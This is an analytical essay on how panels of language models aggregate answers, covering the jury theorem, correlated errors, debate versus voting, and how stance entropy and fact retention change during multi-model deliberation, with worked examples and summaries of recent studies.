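A model can reasonably change its answer because another model disagrees. Suppose model P is right on 80% of two-option questions and model Q on 60%, and their errors are independent. P is right and Q wrong on $0.8 \times 0.4 = 32\%$ of questions, and the reverse holds on $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$. When they disagree, P is right about 73% of the time. Q would therefore be more accurate if it yielded to P, even without reading P's argument, while P would be less accurate if it yielded to Q.

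When two equally accurate copies of a model disagree on a two-option question, each is right half the time, so neither can expect to be right more often by switching to the other's answer. Qwen2.5 32B nevertheless gave up its own answer in 80% of disagreements with a copy of itself, which looks like a failure.

The same reasoning applies to the number of participants who agree. If Q is right 60% of the time and two equally accurate participants with independent errors both give the same opposing answer, they are right in 60% of those cases. If the two always make the same errors, they count as one participant and Q has no reason to change its answer. Following a majority can therefore be sensible, but a model that gives three copies the same weight as three independent sources is overcounting.

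Models also switch answers more readily when they are less certain. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates this effect from a general tendency to follow suggestions, using cases where a user suggests a different answer. Both effects were stronger when the suggested answer was plausible. A careful reasoner would also be more willing to switch when unsure and presented with a plausible alternative, so this behavior is partly reasonable. But the suggestions came from users, and models may respond differently to other models.

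Switching to another model's answer counts as learning if the switch depends on something that bears on the answer, and as failure otherwise. On questions with an answer key, a model that learns should switch to correct answers more often than to wrong ones when the number of speakers and their labels are held constant. It should also respond more to a real track record than to a title, and more to new arguments than to repetition. The findings on track record are evidence of learning, but those on labels are evidence of failure.

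Some of these tests still work for the bus question, even though it has no answer key. The organiser can give Q one version of P's case with correct ridership figures and another with figures that contradict the city's own data. If Q switches equally often after both, it is not checking the evidence. Another test compares P and R repeating one argument with P and R giving different arguments for the same policy. If Q switches just as often after the repeated argument, the content of the second argument had no additional effect.

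A model that passes both tests may still defer to P on matters where P has no special competence. If P knows more about ridership, Q has good reason to accept its forecast. But P's greater concern for low fares is a priority, and P's record on factual questions gives Q no reason to adopt it.

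## What agreement says about correctness

Agreement among models can be evidence that an answer is right, but only if the question has a right answer. A forecast of how many extra passengers free buses would attract can turn out right or wrong. A recommendation to make the buses free depends partly on priorities, and agreement among the models can't show that their priorities are the right ones for the city. Even for the forecast, the strength of the evidence depends on how the models came to agree.

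### The jury theorem and a copied draft

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters who choose between two answers, one of which is right. The theorem has two conditions. The first is competence, which means that each voter is right more than half the time. The second is independence, which means that one voter's being right or wrong has no bearing on whether another is. If an odd number $n$ of voters are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

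$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five models err independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such models, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time. If each of the five models is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more models lowers that figure further.

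To see what happens without independence, suppose the fifth model writes a draft. Each of the other four copies its answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. When the draft is right, each of the four is right with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$. When the draft is wrong, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Every model is still right 70% of the time overall, but the votes now mean something different:

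| Vote | How often, independent | Majority right | How often, with copying | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.1% | 98.6% | 41.9% | 87.2% |
| 4–1 | 38.9% | 92.7% | 37.8% | 69.4% |
| 3–2 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 20.3% | 50.1% |
| All votes | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 73.0% |

When models on a panel copy answers, unanimous votes are more than twice as common, and a unanimous answer is about nine times as likely to be wrong (12.8%, against 1.4% without copying). The panel's majority answer is then only 3 percentage points more accurate than a single model's. An organiser who sees one 5–0 vote can't tell whether it came from a panel with copying or one without.

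### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can lose independence without reading one another's answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

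Models often give the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Copies of one model share even more errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. A model's answers to a question varied almost independently around their average. Asking the same model again therefore averages out the random variation but not the error its answers share.

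Choosing models from different developers may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference for models of the same family. The 2025 study also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, so the best available models may form a less independent panel than mediocre ones.

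Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent votes, as Batra and colleagues did for three copies of one model, but for a panel of different models. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The five models that copy a draft in the invented example are worth 2.08 votes.

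All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that independent models of the same ability would have been right on 99.99%. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared answers marked wrong may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

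Models' errors can also be correlated because some questions are harder for all of them. Suppose five models are each right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both, and answer each question independently. Their average accuracy is 70%, but they are unanimous 33% of the time and their majority is right only 75% of the time. More unanimity than the jury theorem predicts is therefore not enough to show that the models copied one another.

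### Voting before and after discussion

Discussion might make up for shared errors if it helped models recognise the right answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate alone doesn't raise expected accuracy. They treat a model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball, and for each answer it reads from another model, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

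Suppose the urn holds $S$ balls and a share $p$ of them have the colour of the right answer. The model then reads $n$ answers from others that are, on average, equally likely to be right. These add $np$ balls of the right colour on average, so the expected new share is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p.$$

Such a process is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate can move a model towards or away from the right answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

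The proof assumes that a model counts answers and ignores the quality of their reasons. If right answers came with more convincing arguments, each would count for more than a wrong answer, and debate would raise accuracy. The theorem is therefore compatible with good arguments being useful, but it shows that discussion can help only if the right answer has some such advantage.

Debate can also make the final vote less accurate even when each participant stays as accurate as before. In the copying example, the majority vote's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 73.0% while every model stays at 70%.

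Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All copies read one another, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All copies read one another, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
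| One central copy writes each update, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| One central copy writes each update, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without debate had the highest average for both models. With Qwen, its lead over two-round debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting stayed ahead even without arithmetic. The version with a central copy, which resembles a panel with a drafter, averaged below a single copy. With Qwen, it did worse than a single copy mainly on arithmetic and school mathematics, and better on medicine and common-sense questions.

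*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three different models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of real events. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the methods section and GPT-4o in the results section. All three received the same search results and had to decide whether each event had happened. In one run, they answered independently and voted. In another, they answered, read one another's reasoning and answered again.

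| Run | When the models agreed | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | All three gave the same answer | 82.3% | 88.34% |
| Independent vote | Split two to one | 17.7% | 57.82% |
| Discussion | All three agreed in round one | 84.3% | 80.24% |
| Discussion | All three agreed only in round two | 4.9% | 56.90% |
| Discussion | Still split after round two | 10.8% | 52.71% |

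The independent vote was right on 82.93% of all questions, compared with 76.11% for the panel with discussion. Kota attributes the difference to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but mistaken model talks another out of a correct answer. The OpenAI model abandoned 26 correct answers and corrected 16 wrong ones, while DeepSeek abandoned three and corrected nine.

These flips can't explain all of the loss. Of the three models' 3,567 answers, 45 changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if each of the 45 had made the panel get a question wrong and none of the 43 had made it get one right, accuracy would have fallen by 3.8 points, and the actual gap was 6.8.

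The flips imply that the OpenAI model was right about 75% of the time in the first round of the discussion run, compared with 82% in its independent run. The other two models were also 5 to 6 points less accurate in that round, before they had read each other's answers. Kota describes the two first rounds as identical, but the discussion run had its own prompts, and differences in the prompts or the model version could have lowered its accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence that discussion does harm.

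Unanimity was a useful sign of correctness when the three models answered independently. They were right 88% of the time when they agreed and 58% when they split. If their errors had been independent, three models of this ability would have been unanimous on about 56% of questions and right on 99% of those. On questions where they first disagreed, accuracy was only about 4 points higher when they reached agreement in round two than when they stayed split. With 58 questions in one group and 129 in the other, chance could easily produce that difference.

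When the models agreed, their stated confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among unanimous answers in the independent run, those with average confidence above the median were right 97.87% of the time, while the rest were right 75.42% of the time. High confidence made no clear difference to accuracy when the models disagreed. Someone running such a setup could use a confidence cut-off to decide which unanimous answers a person should check, after testing it on new questions.

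### Choosing a draft after more deliberation

*DeliberationBench* tests whether a more elaborate procedure picks better answers from the same kind of drafts. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 270 questions, and the researchers repeated the whole test three times. In the simplest method, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. The other methods were blind ranking, scoring against a list of criteria, and the senate debate, in which models defended the drafts before GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o then judged which method had produced the best answer.

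| Method | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks the best draft | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Blind ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring against criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Senate debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4o was judging its own choices. It had picked the simplest method's answer as the best of five, so it was already inclined to prefer that answer. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts overall and 78.1% of those in favour of the simplest method. In *When Agents Disagree*, a similar overlap between selectors and judges inflated the advantage of choosing one answer over merging several.

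The four win rates also add up to 100%, so the 13.8% appears to be the debate's share of wins among all four methods, which is a harder standard than beating the simplest method head to head. Ranking and scoring involve no exchange between models. The results are a reason to try a simple choice among drafts before running a debate, but they provide little evidence on whether models give better answers after reading one another's responses.

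### Decision rules and independent drafts

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules. Its main tests used three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with different expert personas. Voting rules outscored consensus rules by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules did better by 2.8 points on knowledge questions.

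On the three reasoning tasks, the advantage of voting over consensus was 26.4 points for murder mysteries, 13.1 for reading comprehension and 0.2 for StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that take several steps to answer. Panels needed 1.42 rounds on average to reach consensus and 3.38 to decide by vote, because voting started only after the third round. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the longer discussion.

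Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the copies often approved every answer, which left a tie. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct.

In the ordinary discussions that Kaesberg and colleagues ran, the first copy of the model proposed a solution and the others often just improved it. The researchers tested two ways of keeping more of the copies' own ideas. All-Agents Drafting has every copy write a solution before reading any others. Collective Improvement also removes the conversation, so each copy sees only the solutions from the previous round.

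On StrategyQA, the reported average gain is 3.3 points for All-Agents Drafting and 7.4 for Collective Improvement, which works only with voting. The size of the All-Agents Drafting gain is uncertain, because the summary table shows a gain of 4.5 points, from 58.3% accuracy with ordinary discussion to 62.8%. Both methods made the answers more varied. Telling the copies to be critical made the answers as varied as Collective Improvement did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help more when it comes from independent work than when the organiser asks for disagreement.

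In the same experiments, copies that could read the discussion behind an answer challenged it less often than copies that saw only the answer, by about 10% overall and 60% on StrategyQA. Hiding the discussion may therefore give a more independent check on a finished answer, but not necessarily a better one, since the challenges didn't improve the answers on average and made some of them worse.

### Panels that beat their best member

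A majority vote can be less accurate than the panel's best member even when all errors are independent. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than using the first model alone. If they are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, the majority is right 86.3% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. The vote improves on the best member only if the weaker members outvote it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

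*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) compares majority voting with the best single member in all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models, using MMLU-Pro questions. In every group, the other two members were right on some questions that the best one got wrong. Yet the majority beat the best member in only 9.98% of the groups.

This comparison favours the best member, because Kim identified it from the same questions. When he chose it using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote beat it in 18.71% of groups. This split test is closer to the position of an organiser who has to pick a model in advance. After allowing for the models' abilities, Kim found modestly larger gains in groups whose members shared fewer errors.

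In Kota's independent run, weighting the votes by confidence gave 83.43%, about a point above the best single model. The difference was 12 questions, and Kota reports no statistical test of it. On politics, where the models disagreed relatively often, the gain was 3.2 points. On elections, the best model alone scored 95.0% and the vote scored 91.3%, because the majority sometimes overruled a model that was right.

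Copies of one model can also gain from voting when their mistakes are random slips. In *Debate or Vote*, Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 81.4% for one copy to 99.0% for a vote of five. On medical questions, where the copies are more likely to all lack the same fact, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies personas such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%. The difference is five questions out of 272, so it is only weak evidence that debate between specialists can help.

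These successes mostly involve members of similar ability who make different errors, and a rule that can use those differences to choose the correct answer. Similar ability isn't strictly necessary, since the panels in *When Order Matters* beat their strong member by at least 4 points on average even though the other two members were much weaker. Four rounds of discussion may have given the strong model useful objections, or just more attempts at the question.

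### Why a reliable panel can look divided

An organiser might take disagreement as a sign that a panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that even an ideal panel often looks divided. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two models are on each side. For $K$ independent models that are each right with probability $p$, and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$, the chance of a visible split is

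$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

The two subtracted terms cover the cases in which all the models agree or only one dissents. With 20 models that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two models dissent 61% of the time. As the panel grows, the share of dissenters approaches $q$, here 10%, instead of shrinking to zero.

Adding models makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely. If each model is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at six models for 60% accuracy and 14 for 70%. At 80% accuracy or above, a correct majority is more likely at every group size. A group can be split and still have a correct majority, so the majority doesn't become unreliable just because a split is more likely.

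The size of the split still matters. For independent models of equal ability, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin $d$:

$$\frac{P(\text{majority right})}{P(\text{majority wrong})} = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^d.$$

If each model is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote and a 2–0 vote are equally good evidence, because both have a margin of two. In either case, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. A 3–2 vote has a margin of one, so it is no better than asking a single model.

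Too little disagreement can be a sign that models share errors or copy each other. Sasahara and colleagues call it a dissent deficit when a panel splits less often than independent models would. In the copying example, the rate of 3–2 votes falls from 44% to 20%. Easy questions and unequal abilities can also reduce splits, so the organiser has to allow for both before blaming shared errors or copying. The calculation needs many questions with known answers, so a unanimous vote on one question can't show a dissent deficit.

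### When sharing evidence helps

The urn model treats answers as votes to count. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) instead studies jurors who hold different pieces of evidence and can pool them. The jurors choose between two options, and the better one has more pieces of evidence in its favour. Each juror starts with a random selection of the evidence and supports the option that more of those pieces favour. Jurors who disagree with the majority then reveal their evidence for their own side, and everyone updates.

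Discussion can turn a correct majority into a unanimous mistake. In one example, five pieces of evidence support the better option and four support the worse one, and three jurors each start with three pieces. Two jurors favour the better option. The third reveals two pieces of evidence for the worse option, which changes the other two jurors' minds. Because nobody disagrees any more, nobody reveals the evidence for the better option, and the discussion ends.

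For very large groups, Bauer and Haret prove when this happens. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse, and each juror starts with an odd number $k$ of them:

| Pieces each juror starts with | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 | Starts right, then becomes unanimously wrong |
| 41 to 64 | Starts right, switches to the worse option, then switches back |
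| 69 to 79 | Starts right and stays right |
| 80 or more | Nobody supports the worse option |

Between 64 and 69, the theorem doesn't determine the outcome. In the second row, a few jurors hold so much evidence for the better option that the first disclosure doesn't sway them. They are now the minority, so they reveal what they know and the group switches to the better option. Stopping after one round would leave the group with the wrong answer.

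The model suggests that every participant, including those in the majority, should list their evidence for each option before anyone tries to persuade the others. If P knows of a successful trial of free buses and Q of a failed one, both should report what they know, whichever option is ahead. This also removes the incentive that leads only dissenters to reveal evidence in the model.

Unlike language models, Bauer and Haret's jurors give every piece of evidence equal weight and can't reject a false one. Models trained on similar text may also have little new information to share with each other. In Kota's study, all three models received the same search results, so discussion could bring in different interpretations but hardly any new facts. A better test of whether a panel can combine evidence would give each model different documents and compare the panel with a single model that reads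 them all.

### Reporting two levels of agreement

An organiser should report how many models agreed independently and how many agreed after discussion as two separate numbers. Let $y$ be the panel's conclusion, $a_i^{(0)}$ model $i$'s independent answer and $a_i^{(p)}$ its answer at the end. With $n$ models,

$$A_{\text{independent}} = \frac{\#\{i : a_i^{(0)} = y\}}{n}, \qquad A_{\text{after}} = \frac{\#\{i : a_i^{(p)} = y\}}{n}.$$

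Suppose two five-model panels both end with unanimous support for the same ridership forecast. In the first, all five models gave that forecast independently. In the second, only two did, and the other three adopted it after reading a draft. Reporting "five out of five" for both hides that three models in the second panel first gave other answers.

The level of agreement before discussion is usually the better guide to correctness, because copying during the discussion can't inflate it, though shared errors still can. The level after discussion matters to an organiser who needs a text that all the models will endorse. It is a much weaker guide to whether the answer is right, since discussion can produce near-universal agreement without improving accuracy, as it did among the model copies that Batra and colleagues studied.

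Percentages alone don't show how reliable either kind of agreement is. For factual questions, the organiser can test the panel on similar questions with known answers and record how often it is right at each level of agreement. A report could then read: "All three models gave this answer independently. On 200 test questions, such answers were right 88% of the time." The organiser should also say whether the participants were different models or copies of one model.

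No test set can supply such a figure for the bus question. The report can still give both counts and the models' positions: "One of three models independently recommended free travel for low-income residents, while the other two recommended free buses for everyone and more frequent service. After two rounds of discussion, all three endorsed free travel for low-income residents."

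## What happens to the range of conclusions

Questions about ethics, policy, design or taste can have several defensible answers, and a panel that discusses one may end with fewer answers than it started with. The organiser can measure this by comparing the spread of the participants' independent answers before discussion with the spread of their final positions. The organiser can also repeat the discussion with a different drafter, speaking order or wording, and measure how much the panel's conclusions vary between runs.

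These three can change separately. In an invented example, two panels on bus policy start with the same three answers of free buses for everyone (P), more frequent buses (Q) and free travel for low-income residents (R). Each panel runs once with each drafter.

| Drafter | Panel 1 ends with | Panel 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| P | All three for free buses for everyone | Two for free travel for low-income residents, one for more frequent buses |
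| Q | All three for more frequent buses | The same split |
| R | All three for free travel for low-income residents | The same split |

Panel 1 always adopts the drafter's proposal unanimously, a pattern visible only across multiple runs. Panel 2 is never unanimous, but it reaches the same conclusion whichever model drafts the proposal.

### Stance entropy

Stance entropy, the measure of how widely positions are spread, depends on the share $p_k$ of participants that takes each position $k$:

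$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is zero when all participants take the same position and highest when every position is equally common. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. For ten participants who split 40/30/30 or 80/10/10 over three positions,

$$H(0.4, 0.3, 0.3) = 0.4 \times 1.32 + 2 \times 0.3 \times 1.74 = 1.57 \text{ bits},$$

$$H(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) = 0.8 \times 0.32 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 3.32 = 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

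Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally common positions, which is 2.97 for the first split and 1.89 for the second.

The formula can also measure variety between runs, with runs in place of participants. Both invented panels start with 1.58 bits among participants, the maximum for three positions. After discussion, Panel 1 has 0 bits among participants and 1.58 between runs, while Panel 2 has 0.92 among participants and 0 between runs.

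Some variety between runs is due to chance. Suppose three drafters each write for ten runs, and each drafter's own proposal wins eight of them while the other two proposals win one each. Each drafter's ten conclusions have an entropy of 0.92 bits, and all 30 together have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The difference, 0.66 bits, is the variety associated with the drafter. With so few runs, this difference tends to be above zero even if the drafter has no effect. To check whether chance could explain it, the organiser can shuffle the drafters' names among the runs many times and compare the resulting differences with 0.66 bits.

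*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) applied entropy to groups of five GPT-3.5-turbo agents, sorting them into seven classes that ranged from complete agreement to five different opinions. A higher value isn't better in itself. *PsyMemBehav* (2026), which simulates social-media discussions, divides entropy by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. In one real discussion, 83% of the comments were neutral and the entropy was 0.523. The closest simulation scored 0.744, so its comments were more varied than the human ones.

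### What entropy misses

Entropy depends only on the shares, not on what the positions are. If a panel moves from two-to-one in favour of free buses to two-to-one against, its entropy stays the same. A 67/33 split between two positions has the same 0.92 bits as the 80/10/10 split between three. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the positions are, so a disagreement between spending 3 million and 4 million counts as much as one between 3 million and 10 million.

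New and merged positions are a problem because somebody has to decide which positions to count. Suppose P and Q agree on free travel for low-income residents this year and more frequent buses next year. This compromise isn't on a list of the three original policies, and classifying it as one of them would make it look like a victory for R.

Participants can also hold the same position for different reasons. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared models' arguments on public debates with those of human writers. When the prompt asked for several diverse answers, 49.6% of the models' responses supported the proposition, almost the same as the human share of 49.7%. The two groups were therefore equally varied by yes-or-no entropy, at 1 bit each. But a typical model produced only about half of the main arguments people made.

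Models' answers can also converge while their reasons stay apart. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that debate on medical questions reduced the detectable contradictions between models but made their reasoning less similar in meaning. A single model's reasons can also vary with its audience. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes a model that endorsed a proposal both publicly and off the record, although contradictions between its two explanations increased in the second turn.

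*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of human deliberation, separates three kinds of opinion change: people moving relative to one another, the group becoming more or less dispersed, and people with extreme opinions softening them. Entropy measures only the second, at best. Reporting it alongside the flip rate and the reasons given for each position would cover much of what it leaves out.

### Model discussions compared with human ones

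*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower stance entropy, meaning less varied positions, in discussions among models than in human discussions of contested issues. The study used 710 personal conflicts from "Am I the Asshole" and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke each case into short facts and marked the important ones, meaning those whose omission could change a reader's judgement. Each participant received some of the facts and an assigned yes-or-no answer before three rounds of discussion. Most panels consisted of copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash.

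In the GPT-4.1 panels, entropy fell from round to round, whether each copy read all the others or only its neighbours in a chain or tree. Wan and colleagues plot the entropies but don't list the values, so the direction of the difference from human discussions is clearer than its size. With only two possible answers, the difference can be at most 1 bit.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much less varied the models' judgements are than people's. For the personal conflicts, Wan and colleagues kept only posts on which human judgements were widely spread. Their cut-off was an entropy of 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 81 to 19 if they measured it in bits. The models also had to read other responses and revise their view three times, which people who comment on a post don't necessarily do. A fairer comparison would use people who had discussed the question for as long as the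 models did.

The models' opening disagreement was partly artificial, since the organisers had assigned the answers. Wan and colleagues found that the panel's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly in 59–76% of cases, depending on the model, the material and whose responses each panel member read. They conclude that discussion moves the panel back towards the answer the model already favoured. This is plausible for the higher figures, but 59% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance on a yes-or-no question.

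One of the published discussions shows how a yes-or-no measure can hide a compromise. A woman has reminded her boyfriend several times to renew his passport before a trip they have both paid for. She plans to say nothing more and travel alone if he misses the deadline. One copy of GPT-4.1 began with the assigned view that she was wrong. By the third round, its position was that her choice wasn't wrong but one last warning would be slightly better. Wan and colleagues count this as a reversal, but it is also a new position that a "yes" or "no" label can't record.

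The participants' statements also contained fewer facts as the discussion continued. The table shows the share of important facts from the news articles that at least one participant still mentioned after three rounds. In the single-model panels listed here, every copy of the model read all the other copies' statements.

| Panel | Important facts still mentioned |
|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-4.1 | 32.2% |
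| Copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% |
| Copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 59.8% |

Copies of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the important facts in discussion, but only 19.2% when they revised their statements for three rounds without reading one another's, so most of the loss came from the exchange. Lack of space may be one reason, because each copy had to respond to the others in a single paragraph. From the first round on, the copies also saw only the previous statements, not the original facts, so any fact that no copy repeated was lost.

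Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual participants, but their score also falls when a participant picks up new facts. If a participant starts with four facts, keeps them all and adds four from the others, its score drops from 1 to 0.5.

Wan and colleagues told the models to be stubborn and to change their views only in response to overwhelming evidence. This kept stance entropy much higher but made little difference to how many facts the models retained, so a panel can keep disagreeing and still lose the information behind the disagreement.

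Wan and colleagues also tried mixing models. The panel with three developers' models retained more facts than the one with three GPT versions, and they conclude that mixing slows the loss of facts. But the three-developer panel retained fewer facts than copies of Gemini or Qwen alone, and only slightly more than the average of the three single-model panels (56%). It may have done better than the GPT panel because it included two models that drop fewer facts than GPT does. This test measured facts and similarity of wording, so it doesn't show whether mixing models preserves positions.

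*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that messages in conversations between models were more alike than messages in human group chats, and Reza's debaters ended with similar texts even with a neutral moderator. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found no single pattern of convergence when different models debated in pairs. Some models moved away from their assigned side, while Grok strongly supported its side throughout. Convergence is common enough that organisers have reason to check for it, but it depends on the models and the protocol.

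### Shared understanding or imitation

Models can also converge on how they describe something. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) studied groups of models that labelled 500 online comments with short themes, as social scientists do when they analyse interviews. The study used comments on which human annotators had disagreed about toxicity. Each group had two, three or five models, drawn from Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma and Mistral. There were 7,500 discussions, which ran for one to five rounds.

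The models' labels became more similar in wording over five rounds. With five models and a prompt that defined what a label is, their average overlap rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.71 after five, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for a social scientist's perspective instead, it rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The choice of prompt therefore affected overlap far more than the four additional rounds did.

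Parfenova and colleagues also measured the range of meanings by turning the labels into embeddings and estimating their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. In its standard form, the estimate uses each label's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_{1}$, and to its second-nearest, $r_{2}$:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

With five models, the estimate fell from 7.66 before discussion to 0.42 at the end, and about half of the drop came in the first round. With three models it fell from 7.94 to 0.64, but with two it fell only from 13.55 to 13.11.

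Parfenova and colleagues interpret the fall as a narrowing of meaning, not only of wording, but it could also come from copied labels. Under the formula, an estimate of 7.66 means that the second-nearest label is typically about 1.14 times as far away as the nearest, while 0.42 means that it is about 11 times as far away. Near-duplicates can produce a ratio that large because the nearest label is then very close, and a dimension below 1 is hard to interpret in any other way. The average similarity between labels also rose only slightly, as would be expected if models copied labels for the same comment while labels for different comments stayed distinct.

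Two of their examples show why more overlap isn't necessarily an improvement. In one discussion, the opening labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion". All five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which leaves out the idea of enabling. In another, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", a clear version of what most of them had already proposed. Overlap rose more in the first discussion, which lost a theme, than in the second (0.61 versus 0.45).

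The protocol made imitation easy because the models took turns and read one-sentence summaries of everything said so far. They could adopt a phrase without working out what it covered. The study also had no run in which the models revised their labels alone. To test for shared understanding, an organiser could give each model new comments separately and ask which of them fit the agreed label. Models that understand the label in the same way should choose mostly the same comments.

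Evidence from inside models also suggests that adopting a new answer doesn't erase the earlier one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, the researchers could still detect the premise behind the original answer in the model's internal activity, along with the premise behind the majority's answer. This alone doesn't show hidden disagreement, because a model may represent an argument that it has considered and rejected. When the researchers strengthened the original premise inside the models, only the Qwen models returned to their first answer.

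### Is convergence the purpose or a loss?

On one view, the purpose of deliberation is convergence, because exchanging reasons should eliminate mistaken and poorly supported positions. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) draws on the work of Jürgen Habermas and James Fishkin. Habermas, a philosopher, argued that legitimate collective decisions come from discussion governed by fair procedures. Fishkin, a political scientist, developed deliberative polls, which suggest that people reach better-informed judgements after structured discussion. But participants in Fishkin's polls don't have to agree. They fill in a confidential questionnaire at the end, and the organisers report the spread of opinion.

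*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) calls convergence a failure on policy questions with no correct answer, because a panel of models is valuable there for showing where different perspectives lead. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* adds that measuring quality by consensus can miss cases where one participant dominates or the group agrees too early.

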